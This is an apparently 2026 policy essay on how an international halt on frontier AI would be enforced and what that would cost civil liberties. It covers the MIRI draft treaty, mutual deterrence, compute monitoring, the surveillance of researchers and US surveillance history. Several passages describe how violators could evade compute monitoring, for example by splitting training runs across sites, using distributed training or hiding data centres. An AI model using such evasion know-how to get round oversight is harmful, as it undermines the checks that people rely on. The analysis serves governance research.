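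Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal figures from OpenAI and Google are far below influential forecasts, and that the gap is growing. No one, therefore, has yet observed a tenfold acceleration. But the cost of AI help already favours rich companies. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of it a day at customer prices. An outside laboratory would pay $240,000 a day for a hundred researchers to each use that much, while OpenAI pays only the cost of running its own models.

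The leading companies also do not sell everything they have. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in the Firefox browser. TecAdmin reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer safeguards, and that only organisations Anthropic has verified may use it. There are good reasons to keep such systems away from criminals, but these restrictions let a few executives decide who may use the strongest hacking tools, and public rankings do not show how far ahead their companies are.

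So far, weaker versions of these abilities have spread anyway. In an experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It found the flaws through published security fixes that users had not yet installed, which is easier than finding unknown flaws. The model failed against Chrome. Restricting access seems to limit a capability to a few groups for months rather than years.

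So far, a race has not left AI in the hands of one company, and it might not do so. The claim that it will depends mostly on automated research, which has begun but is far from complete. Even a large lead would not guarantee power. Barnett and Scher list obstacles that a national project would face, including sabotage by rivals, theft of its models and the difficulty of turning better AI into lasting control over other countries. They cite these obstacles to argue against such a project, but the same obstacles also make it less likely that the winner of a race would rule the world. Most of them would not protect the winner's own citizens from a government that took over the leading company, or from a coup by the company's leaders.

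### Time for better institutions

Scher and colleagues expect that world leaders would want at least several years to deal with problems such as concentrated power, and they suggest that leaders could require progress on them before ending the halt. But governments would have to use the time well, because the enforcement agencies could become harder to abolish in the meantime.

An early halt would need less policing than a late one. Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and Scher and colleagues say this would require more invasive measures. A government that raced for several years and then halted could end up with both stronger AI and stronger powers over its citizens. People who expect a halt eventually therefore have a reason to want it soon, even if their main concern is civil liberty, though this argument doesn't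 apply for those who think governments will never need one.

### Regulating at home

A state that feared concentrated power could regulate AI only at home, without intercepting foreign messages or planning to bomb data centres. It could require audits, limit the government's own use of AI and force companies to disclose what their unreleased systems can do. OpenAI itself says that the law should require laboratories to report signs that AI is accelerating AI research.

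Scher and colleagues answer that an American pause would buy only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China that nobody enforced in other countries might last a couple of years. The six-month estimate is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

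This argument works well against a proposal to stop AI in one country. It is less effective against rules about who may control AI and for what purpose, because those rules would protect Americans from their own government and companies even while development continued abroad. The rules would fail if a foreign state gained a decisive advantage, and Congress would face constant pressure to relax them for fear of that outcome. Someone who thinks such an advantage is unlikely can reasonably prefer domestic rules to a worldwide halt.

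### Terms of a fair comparison

A halt and a race have to be compared over the same period. Within a year, a halt would have created new agencies, while a race might not yet have produced anything much more dangerous than existing models. Over thirty years, a race would have far more time to produce a superintelligence, and the agencies would have far more time to entrench themselves.

A comparison of a race and a halt also has to consider the same level of AI capability, as well as the same date, because a halt is meant to keep AI weaker than a race would make it. On any given date, a government enforcing a halt would have more inspectors and weaker AI than one that had raced. When superintelligence first becomes possible, a country that had raced might have had only a few years to prepare, while one that had enforced a halt might have had decades but would also have lived with the enforcement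 agencies for all of them.

A comparison between a halt and a race should assume the same government in both cases. Critics of enforcement tend to imagine an ambitious president controlling the inspectors, while supporters tend to imagine an ambitious owner controlling a superintelligence. Under a halt, an ambitious president would have a register of every large cluster, files on AI researchers, and the models that existed when the halt began. In a race, the president would have no such register or files, but would have legal authority over the companies with the strongest AI in the world. Which position is more dangerous depends largely on how much stronger the models become before the president is due to leave office.

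## The view that divided control can contain the danger

Some researchers think a government's inspectors and spies may be much less dangerous if it needs the agreement of others before it uses its enforcement powers, or knows that others can stop it. Scher and colleagues briefly suggest this when they list multilateral controls among the safeguards against misuse, along with narrow legal authority and transparency. Comparisons of a halt with a race usually assume instead that one president commands whatever powers exist.

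Governments can divide control by requiring several of them to agree before anyone acts, or by allowing any one of them to act alone. Requiring agreement makes it harder for a reckless leader to abuse the powers, but it may let a violator block enforcement. Allowing each government to act alone prevents violators from blocking enforcement but leaves nothing to restrain the enforcers. The main proposals combine the two approaches in different ways.

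| Arrangement | Who gathers information | Who decides | Who acts | Who can block action | What stays in purely national hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state acting alone | Its own intelligence services | Its head of government | Its hackers and armed forces | No foreign government | Everything |
| Mutual deterrence | Each power's spies, perhaps with agreed inspections | Each power separately | Each power, perhaps with joint off-switches | Nobody, though each power risks retaliation | Espionage, sabotage and the choice to attack |
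| MIRI draft agreement | International staff, American and Chinese inspectors, national intelligence services | The Executive Council on inspections of suspected sites and treaty changes; any member on the use of force | Inspectors and member governments | The United States or China, except that nobody can veto force in advance | Intelligence services, police and armed forces |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | An international organisation, with member states watching too | The organisation, or a large minority of members for a shutdown | The organisation cuts off access; members shut down or destroy chips | Members can pause development, but a majority cannot veto a shutdown | Armed forces and intelligence services |

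### One state acting alone

The simplest arrangement needs no treaty, and Scher and colleagues cite the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent for it. The United States and Israel reportedly built Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and the United States followed nine days later.

A government could treat foreign AI projects in the same way. Other countries might retaliate, but the government would not need their consent, so any restraint would have to come from its own courts and legislature. It could also exempt its own AI projects, which makes this arrangement a natural fit for a monopoly regime.

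### Mutual deterrence

Rivals might not let one state build a monopoly. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage any AI project that seemed likely to give one country lasting dominance. They would have reason to strike before the project was finished, because they would be in danger whether its owners kept control of their AI or lost it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and they deny that they are advocating attacks.

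Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of escalation in which rivals first spy on a developer's staff and messages, then covertly sabotage its work, such as by degrading a training run. The rivals then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical attacks on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Building underground would offer little protection, because it could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime. To keep the standoff from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks a harmless facility by mistake.

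Deterrence of this kind could protect citizens as a side effect. A president who wanted to build a superintelligence and rule through it would have to get past foreign saboteurs as well as domestic opponents. But a president who used existing AI to watch political opponents would not threaten China, so China would have no reason to interfere. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, but they discuss this as a result of one state gaining a monopoly on power, and a government can spy on its own citizens without such a monopoly.

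The standoff would also give security agencies more to do at home. Each government would expect foreign spies in its AI companies, including employees whom a rival had blackmailed. The obvious response would be to vet researchers, monitor their messages and move their work into government facilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies protect their models against well-funded terrorists but not against the most capable foreign states, and they prefer light regulation to nationalisation. This fits their theory, because rivals can deter a project only if they can penetrate it. But a government would have to leave its most valuable technology exposed to hostile intelligence services, and security officials would probably resist.

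### The MIRI draft's Executive Council

Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as ineffective because each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and armed forces want the capabilities the moratorium would forbid. The MIRI draft agreement provides for inspections and the threat of force to meet that objection. Its Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must reach consensus before it adopts an amendment or orders a challenge inspection (an inspection of a site where a member suspects cheating). Either country can also veto decisions by the Technical Body, whose head they jointly appoint and can recall. Other members may suggest changes, and the Council may invite them to its discussions, but they have no vote.

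Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may respond with sabotage, seizures or strikes, which the draft calls "protective actions". Except in emergencies these are a last resort, and the member must publish its reasons. The Council reviews the action only afterwards. The draft therefore requires more agreement before inspectors enter a suspicious building in a member country than before another member bombs it. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think no treaty could stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

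The draft would therefore take away little of an American president's existing freedom to use force abroad. A review might not limit it much either. The Council can respond to an unjustified attack by requiring extra monitoring, making the attacker give up AI hardware or calling for sanctions. But if those responses need consensus, as the draft's general rule on Council decisions suggests, either founder could block a response to its own attack.

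The voting rules also make the limits hard to relax. A newly elected Congress that wanted looser research restrictions would need China's agreement. Otherwise the United States would have to withdraw, which requires giving a year's notice and either destroying every large AI cluster in the country or moving it abroad under arrangements the Council approves. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that the limits can withstand short-term political pressure. But if voters think enforcement has gone too far, the Congress they elect can restrain US agencies only within the terms of the treaty, and it cannot loosen those terms by itself.

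### An international organisation with national off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a recent proposal under which European governments would take the first steps, would put most frontier AI development under international control. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier chips at a few remote sites and develop AI there. Countries could use these systems for approved purposes, and the organisation would monitor all their contact with the outside world. Unlike a halt regime, this arrangement would let development continue unless members voted to pause it, and no single state would have a monopoly.

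The proposed organisation is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four neighbours founded in the early 1950s to put their heavy industries under a common authority. It would have a similarly strong executive, with a parliament able to dismiss it. Member states would hold remote off-switches for the chips, and a vote by perhaps 30 per cent of members could trigger a shutdown. That is three governments in a group of ten, or 58 if all 193 members of the United Nations joined. If the wrong people took control of the organisation, a state with suitable missiles could destroy the sites housing the chips.

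The proposal's main argument about domestic politics is that shared control might reduce the pressure to automate enough for governments to keep people in charge. This does not depend on foreigners protecting another country's citizens. Governments have treated people fairly well partly because they needed their work, taxes and military service. In a race, each government would be under pressure to automate its offices and armed forces before its rivals did, and would then need its people less. Some oil-rich states are already less accountable to their citizens because they can fund themselves without them. Mutual deterrence would leave the pressure to automate in place, because countries with equally good AI could still compete over how aggressively they used it.

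This is a good reason to prefer cooperation to a race, but it also applies to a halt, which would limit how much work a government could automate. The organisation would also be a tempting target for a takeover, because whoever controlled its executive would control most of the world's frontier AI. The country that hosted a site could send in soldiers before other members had voted, and the off-switches would then have to work on chips held by a hostile government. A minority able to shut down the system could also threaten to do so for reasons unrelated to safety, such as winning a trade dispute.

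### What foreign partners would notice at home

Partners under any of these arrangements would mostly be looking for forbidden AI, not for the abuse of citizens. The MIRI draft requires challenge inspectors to pass on only information relevant to the agreement. Inspectors who found an ordinary data centre using old models to read opposition politicians' messages would have no violation to report.

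Better inspection technology could further limit what inspectors can see. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day inspect a site and report only whether it is creating dangerous new models, so that companies and armies need not fear for their secrets. Stronger protection for legitimate secrets would also hide more domestic repression. The Multi-Sovereign organisation would see more, because it would monitor how governments used its AI and could refuse some requests. But its members would first have to agree on what counts as repression, and some would have good reason not to.

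The draft does protect whistleblowers from their own governments. Members may not punish people who report violations, must offer asylum to whistleblowers from other countries, and must treat confidentiality agreements that would silence them as void. Mistreating a whistleblower is also a violation, so China could formally object if the United States jailed an engineer for exposing a secret training run. But the protection covers only reports about breaches of the agreement or other serious risks of human extinction, so it would not cover an official who revealed that the research agency was following journalists.

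Foreign partners could even add to what a government knows about its own people. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and provide the auditors. Their reports are meant to protect privacy, but the Technical Body passes everything to both governments unfiltered, so American intelligence could end up with what a Chinese auditor learned about an American scientist. A researcher's home government may also supervise interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials. This protects the researcher from foreign pressure, but makes it difficult to complain about the home government while its representative is in the room.

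### Whether partners could expose a secret project

Foreign inspectors would be most useful against a leader who wanted to build a secret national AI project. Under the draft, each country must update its register of large clusters at least every 90 days and give the Technical Body 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. The Technical Body must approve each move, and inspectors may watch it. To divert 10,000 chips from a commercial data centre to a military base, a US president would have to deceive Chinese inspectors as well as American officials. The easiest excuse would be an emergency, when the draft lets a government move chips first and explain as soon as practicable.

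The protection is weaker at sites that a government never declared. Any member can request a challenge inspection, but the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The inspected country must also approve the individual inspectors, and it need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Adding members to the Council would not solve the problem, because each new member could shield itself or an ally. Inspections would be much harder to block if they went ahead unless most members objected, but the great powers might refuse to sign a treaty with that rule.

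Blocking an inspection would still be risky. China would learn where to point its satellites, and it could respond with sabotage, strikes or withdrawal. The veto would therefore leave a secret project at risk and turn a dispute over access into a confrontation between nuclear powers.

After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme of about 40,000 people, which Western intelligence badly underestimated until defectors described it. The convention had no inspectors, so the case is weak evidence about how well inspectors would do, but it supports the draft's emphasis on whistleblowers, who may know about work that satellites and foreign officials cannot see.

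### How rivalry could strengthen security agencies

Because the MIRI draft leaves intelligence gathering to national agencies, the United States and China would each have to watch the other for cheating while guarding their own secrets from foreign inspectors. An American engineer who became friendly with a Chinese inspector would probably attract the FBI's attention.

Smaller countries would feel this pressure too. MIRI says that watching countries that refuse to join the agreement would be expensive, and that small members have less intelligence infrastructure. It suggests that larger members share the cost and pool their intelligence. A small democracy could then either build up its security services or depend on information from Washington and Beijing that it could do little to check.

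Inspections might also reduce spying, since a government that can send inspectors has less need to intercept messages. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend inspections partly for this reason. But in the MIRI draft, inspections and intelligence work support each other, and nothing requires spying to shrink as inspections improve. Whether intelligence agencies grew would depend mostly on how much the founders trusted each other, and at the start they would have very little trust.

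### Whether partners would punish a coup

A leader who seized power might lose the cooperation of other countries. Chinese inspectors could refuse to approve medium-sized training runs in the United States, and China could share less intelligence or leave the agreement. Under the Multi-Sovereign strategy, other members could cut off AI systems that the new regime used to run its offices and police. This threat would be greater if the regime had replaced more of its officials with AI.

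Under the MIRI draft, however, punishing a coup would endanger the halt. A government that believes superintelligence could kill everyone would find it hard to abandon the agreement because its partner has shut down a legislature. The more dangerous it thinks superintelligence is, the less believable its threat to leave becomes. The new ruler could offer to keep the limits only if other countries recognised the regime. A partner also could not lawfully use force to reverse the coup, because the draft forbids using protective actions as a pretext for regime change. That rule is a sensible protection against invasion, but it also protects a government that took power in a coup.

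Mutual deterrence would create a different danger for the usurper. Hendrycks and colleagues say the standoff they describe works only among rational actors. Rivals might doubt that an erratic new ruler was rational and so become quicker to sabotage that country's AI projects. Sabotage could limit the ruler's future power, but it would not restore the old government, and a foreign attack might rally the public behind the new one.

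### Two governments that tolerate each other's repression

If the United States and China relied on each other to prevent a catastrophe, each would hesitate to raise abuses by the other that did not affect AI, and this silence could help the abuses continue even if neither government approved of them. American officials might stop criticising Chinese surveillance that Beijing described as treaty enforcement, and Beijing would have even less reason to object to similar measures in the United States. As a one-party state, China could not easily present itself as a defender of American elections.

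MIRI says that people who do dangerous AI research should know they risk arrest even if they move to a country outside the agreement. Either government could exploit that threat by accusing a troublesome scientist of banned research and asking the other for help. If she fled to the other country and said she had exposed a violation, officials there would have to decide whether she was a whistleblower with a right to asylum or a fugitive. If they needed her government's cooperation soon afterward, they would have a strong reason to send her back.

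Open rivalry makes this kind of collusion less likely. The two governments have long criticised each other's human-rights records, and each would enjoy embarrassing the other. But public criticism is easy, and it would matter only if a government were willing to risk some of its cooperation with the other. A wider Council with several democracies might be more willing to take that risk, provided no single member could silence the rest.

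The draft could also protect officials who expose abuse of the enforcement powers, and let inspectors report any they find. Both changes would make foreign partners more useful to citizens. They would also make the agreement harder to sign, since a government that might accept inspectors looking for chips could refuse inspectors who also reported on its police.

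## How far monitoring would have to reach

Howard thought enforcing a limit on AI would require surveillance of every computer in the world. The MIRI draft agreement begins with data centres and other clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and mostly leaves smaller machines alone. Much of this disagreement is about how small a computer can be and still produce a dangerous model. That size falls as algorithms improve, so a government that inspected only industrial sites in the first year of a halt might see reasons to inspect private homes in the tenth.

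### Large data centres

Few buildings in the world are large enough to hold the chips needed for frontier training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate covers data centres of every kind and probably misses some corporate and Chinese sites. The number is still manageable, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

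Governments can find sites of this size without the owner's help. A 10-megawatt AI data centre may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of tall cooling towers, which are unusual for such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

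Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their dividing line of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But they can't rule out that a determined government could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that, if everything went well, inspectors might need to watch only the world's 50 largest data centres. They think the number would more likely be much larger, especially over time. A violator could split a training run that needs 100,000 chips among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 per cent, a government that wanted to cheat could afford it.

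Monitoring at this scale mostly affects companies and their customers, and how much privacy they lose depends on the method. Scher and Thiergart consider security cameras much less invasive than rerunning part of a company's work to check its declarations, which can expose its code and data. Inspectors could instead measure how much power the chips use, but if the readings looked suspicious, the owner might have to reveal the data anyway. Scher and Thiergart think the danger from AI will outweigh the loss of privacy in most cases. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is less likely could accept the cameras and still refuse the more invasive checks.

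### Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents

Sixteen H100s need only about 16 kilowatts, so neither satellites nor electricity records would reliably reveal them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a 100-kilowatt site looks like any of several million ordinary commercial customers. They cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above that size. They give no figure for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which are probably more numerous.

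To find small clusters, officials would have to go through sales records, require owners to declare their chips, question the technicians who install them, and search suspects' premises. This is closer to tax enforcement than to satellite surveillance. Epoch AI has already traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16 chips.

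This search might be temporary. So few factories make AI chips that governments could track each new one from production to installation. They would then have to search only for chips made before the agreement began, and Scher and colleagues say AI chips typically last only a few years. But the search would end only if the limit stayed at 16. Scher and colleagues think it might have to fall to eight. Owners who had obeyed the old rule would then have to declare their chips or break the new one.

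The choice of 16 H100s depends on how long a cluster would take to complete a forbidden training run. If each H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40 per cent of this capacity, 16 of them would do 6.4 × 10^15 useful operations a second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP, where the draft requires approval, in about 18 days, and 10^24 FLOP, where the main ban begins, in about five years. Scher and colleagues give times less than half as long because they assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation.

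On either assumption, few people would wait long enough to break the main ban with an unmonitored cluster. The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is easier to break. Sixteen H100s would reach it in six months at the slower speed and 73 days at the faster one. A university laboratory could therefore exceed that limit using only hardware it may lawfully keep unmonitored.

Other proposals would monitor fewer people because they set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. *A Narrow Path* would require licenses starting at roughly 100 H100s, and *Keep the Future Human* at roughly 1,000. Both would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit. These plans would spare most university laboratories but allow much more powerful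 models.

### How quickly the 16-chip limit would shrink

*The Closing Window* (2026), by Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for an equally capable model by a factor of three to 60 each year. To keep the same level of assurance, a government would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters at the same rate. The limit would fall from 16 chips to below one in about 2.5 years at the slower rate and about eight months at the faster one.

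The table's last two columns show what would happen if the government left the limit at 16 instead. They give the time 16 H100s would need to match a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train when the agreement began, using the slower of the two speeds above.

| Time since the agreement began | Permitted H100s, 3x a year | Permitted H100s, 60x a year | Training time on 16 H100s, 3x a year | Training time on 16 H100s, 60x a year |
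|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 16 | 16 | 5 years | 5 years |
| 6 months | 9 | 2 | 2.9 years | 8 months |
| 1 year | 5 | 0.3 | 20 months | 30 days |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 0.004 | 7 months | 12 hours |

The 60-fold columns extend the highest estimate for two years, so they should not be read as a forecast. But even at the slower rate, a limit that seemed safe when the agreement began would be inadequate within a few years.

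Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, as much as about two years of ordinary progress would. Another discovery of that size would require cutting the permitted cluster from 16 H100s to about two, perhaps with little warning.

A monopoly regime might not need to follow this decline so closely. Scher and Thiergart note that those with the most chips can also use better algorithms to build still stronger models. A government that only wanted to stay ahead could therefore ignore small clusters for longer. A halt regime has to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger, so in this respect it needs more surveillance than a monopoly.

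Officials might expand monitoring without asking a legislature. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly revise the compute limits and that regulators be able to change them quickly. It cites the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update the Act's threshold without full parliamentary approval. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the Technical Body can change both the FLOP limits and the permitted cluster size in an emergency. Lowering the limits quickly makes sense if a dangerous algorithm is spreading, but each reduction would bring more people under inspection.

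### Internet traffic that might reveal distributed training

Violators could also combine many small clusters over the internet, a method known as distributed training. The MIRI draft already prohibits this by defining a cluster to include chips in different places that work together, but violations would be hard to detect. If 60 clusters of 16 H100s cooperated without losing any efficiency, they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 30 days, using chips that cost about $30 million in 2025. A real attempt would take longer because the clusters would have to keep exchanging data over slow connections. But Barnett reports that large AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish ways of reducing that delay.

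Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or making the permitted clusters smaller. If that were not enough, governments could ask internet service providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, or assign the search to intelligence agencies. He acknowledges that competent violators might evade the providers' checks.

Monitoring internet traffic would affect people who own no AI chips. An internet provider could look for large, regular transfers without reading their contents, but it would have to examine many innocent customers' traffic to find the few training a model. Depending on what the provider recorded, a government could use the same system to learn who communicates with whom. Limiting memory would avoid this, so a government that cared about privacy would have reason to try that first.

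### Researchers

Scher and colleagues estimate how many people have skills relevant to the research that the draft restricts:

| Group | Estimated number | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | A common belief in the industry; the head of an Amazon laboratory put the number he would trust to lead such work below 150 |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | Six companies' model announcements and papers list 2,708 contributors in total; other companies publish no such lists |
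| Attendees of top AI conferences | 70,000 | Estimated attendance |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About 1 million | Ten companies employ 896,000 people, many in unrelated jobs |
| People with at least basic technical AI knowledge | Several million to tens of millions | Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had 8 million users; 4.8 million people had taken one popular online course |

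Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to ban. If officials interviewed all 5,000 company researchers twice a year, they would hold about 40 interviews each working day. Doing the same for 70,000 conference attendees would take 560 interviews a day.

The small number of top researchers also makes it harder for a government to hide a forbidden project. Barnett points out that other countries might notice if many of them disappeared into secret work. But researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. The draft also covers former researchers, because someone who changes profession still knows how to build AI.

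Watching only the leading experts might not be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a different approach to AI without being noticed. After one such discovery, a government would have a strong reason to extend its interviews beyond the original 5,000 people.

### Watching people instead of machines

Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. Koopmanschap and Barten call for further research on how much such restrictions would slow the fall in the compute needed for dangerous models. If efficiency would otherwise triple each year, a research ban that halved the pace of progress would mean the permitted cluster fell below one chip after five years instead of 2.5.

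Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. To keep the permitted cluster at one H100 or more for 20 years, a ban would have to slow progress to about an eighth of the threefold pace, or a thirtieth of the 60-fold pace. Removing research from public journals and large companies might achieve much of this, since most scientists want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Stopping the rest would require watching much more closely what people read, write and discuss.

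Restricting research protects owners of small computers from surveillance by monitoring researchers instead. Far fewer people would be affected, but officials would learn more about each of them. A register of chips lists locations and serial numbers, whereas a file on a researcher might contain interview notes, job changes and reports from colleagues.

Watching a few thousand researchers is much better for most citizens than watching every home computer, but it could do more damage to public debate. AI researchers are among the people best able to explain what a government's systems can do and to challenge its claims about danger. If they need the research agency's approval to work, they may hesitate to criticise it.

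### Consumer hardware

Scher and colleagues agree with Howard that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary consumer computers will eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor all of them, and say that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". Barnett thinks limits based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

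Consumer hardware might become relevant before then if people combined many gaming chips, as cryptocurrency miners already do. Scher and Thiergart warn that preventing this could seriously harm privacy. They also think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large pool of such chips, so a government might not need software on every computer to find one. Koopmanschap and Barten's fairly optimistic conclusions about tracking new chips do not apply to consumer chips, which their analysis excludes.

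Howard is therefore wrong if he means that a halt would need universal surveillance from the start, but he could be right that it would eventually lead there. The moral objection raised by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would not bind a future government. By then, officials might have spent years telling the public that a single violation could kill everyone, and their agencies would have experience searching for small clusters. They would have to give up the halt, accept a greater risk of violations, or start monitoring private computers. Scher and colleagues rely on the research ban to prevent that choice from arising.

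### Why inference is harder to police than training

Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett says that a cluster of only a few can run the finished model. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so a person can store one on a portable drive. Thirteen H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold a model of that size. The MIRI draft lets anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring.

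Deleting a dangerous model would not end the need for monitoring, because other governments could not be sure that every copy was gone. Developers make many copies during training, and employees or foreign spies may have taken one. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks that if a developer creates a catastrophically dangerous model, the response should at least be to monitor the developer's inference and keep watching for leaks.

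Harmful inference is also harder to recognise. Designing a vaccine and designing a biological weapon may look the same to an inspector who measures only how the chips communicate. One solution is to examine what users ask and what the model answers. AI companies already do some of this, for example to catch people seeking help with biological weapons. If a government required such checks and had access to the results, it could monitor everyone who used AI through those companies, even if it never inspected their computers.

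A less intrusive approach would be to let chips run only approved models. Inspectors would then need to know which model was running, but not what people said to it. Barnett says methods for monitoring chips are still mostly prototypes and demonstrations. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a dangerous model in a few secure data centres and monitoring those closely. This could avoid surveillance of private machines, but only if nobody had already stolen or released the model.

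### Whether the models of 2026 already need monitoring

Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to superintelligence through inference alone, so their draft restricts new training but lets people use existing models. Barnett's 2026 plan still treats existing models as safe enough to use, but several developments make that less certain.

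By OpenAI's own measurements, its systems have become much better at research, though they still fail at most tasks that take a person two to eight hours. They might already help researchers enough to weaken a ban aimed only at people, although these results don't show that they could create a superintelligence by themselves. If their help became substantial, officials would have to monitor researchers' AI systems as well as interview the researchers.

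The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 are more alarming, although the assumption in the MIRI draft was about superintelligence, not cyberattacks. Barnett would call a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly, substantially help develop another model that could, or do either after modification. Being able to break into computers does not by itself meet that standard, but a model that could disable hospitals and power grids across a country might.

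A model that seems safe when a company tests it might become dangerous after someone trains it further. Someone with sixteen H100s can do a lot of this training without reaching the draft's limit, and it would be very hard to detect if they already had a copy of the model.

If a halt began in December 2026, the evidence would justify monitoring inference at the leading AI companies, particularly when people used the companies' strongest models for hacking or AI research. It would not yet justify monitoring home computers. But open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed models at hacking. If someone released an open model as capable as Mythos and governments judged it catastrophically dangerous, they would have to control every cluster that could run it or accept that some people would use it unsupervised.

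## What earlier security powers did to domestic freedom

Keeping a halt effective might require inspecting smaller and smaller machines. Officials could also use their powers for purposes unrelated to AI, such as catching drug dealers or discrediting a critic. American governments have faced that temptation with powers they built against atomic spies, communists and terrorists. The cases below all come from the United States, which has published unusually detailed accounts of its own abuses.

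| Power | What the state watched | Secrecy | Abuse that followed | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear secrecy, from 1946 | Weapons knowledge and the people who had it | Very high | Political use of security clearances; hidden experiments on patients | Journalists and declassification, mostly after 1993 |
| Domestic intelligence, 1940s to 1970s | Suspected communists, later protesters of many kinds | Very high | Mass opening of mail; sabotage of lawful groups | A burglary, the press and a Senate inquiry |
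| Warrantless programmes, from 2001 | International calls and emails; records of domestic calls | Very high until leaks in 2005 and 2013 | Bulk collection of innocent people's phone records | Leaks, then new laws |
| Section 702, from 2008 | Foreigners' messages, including those to and from Americans | Public rules and yearly counts; secret targets and some secret rulings | Improper searches about protesters and politicians | Audits, court orders and a 2024 law |
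| Resident inspection of nuclear plants, from the late 1970s | Reactors and the staff who run them | Low | Little against the public; some leniency towards owners | Published reports and an inspector general |
| Chemical weapons inspection, from 1997 | Chemical plants and stockpiles | Moderate, to protect trade secrets | One notorious prosecution under the treaty's domestic law | The Supreme Court |

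### Nuclear secrecy

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bomb project from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act also made knowledge about nuclear weapons secret and, to enforce this, required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of everyone who would have access to that knowledge.

This vetting soon spread to people who had no access to secret information. In 1949 newspapers reported that a physics student with a Commission fellowship belonged to the Communist Party. His research was unclassified, but Congress responded by requiring an FBI investigation of every fellow, whatever the subject.

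The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, lost his security clearance in 1954. The charges against him included his past communist associations, which had been known for years, and his opposition to a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The FBI tapped his phones and passed on what he told his lawyers. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022.

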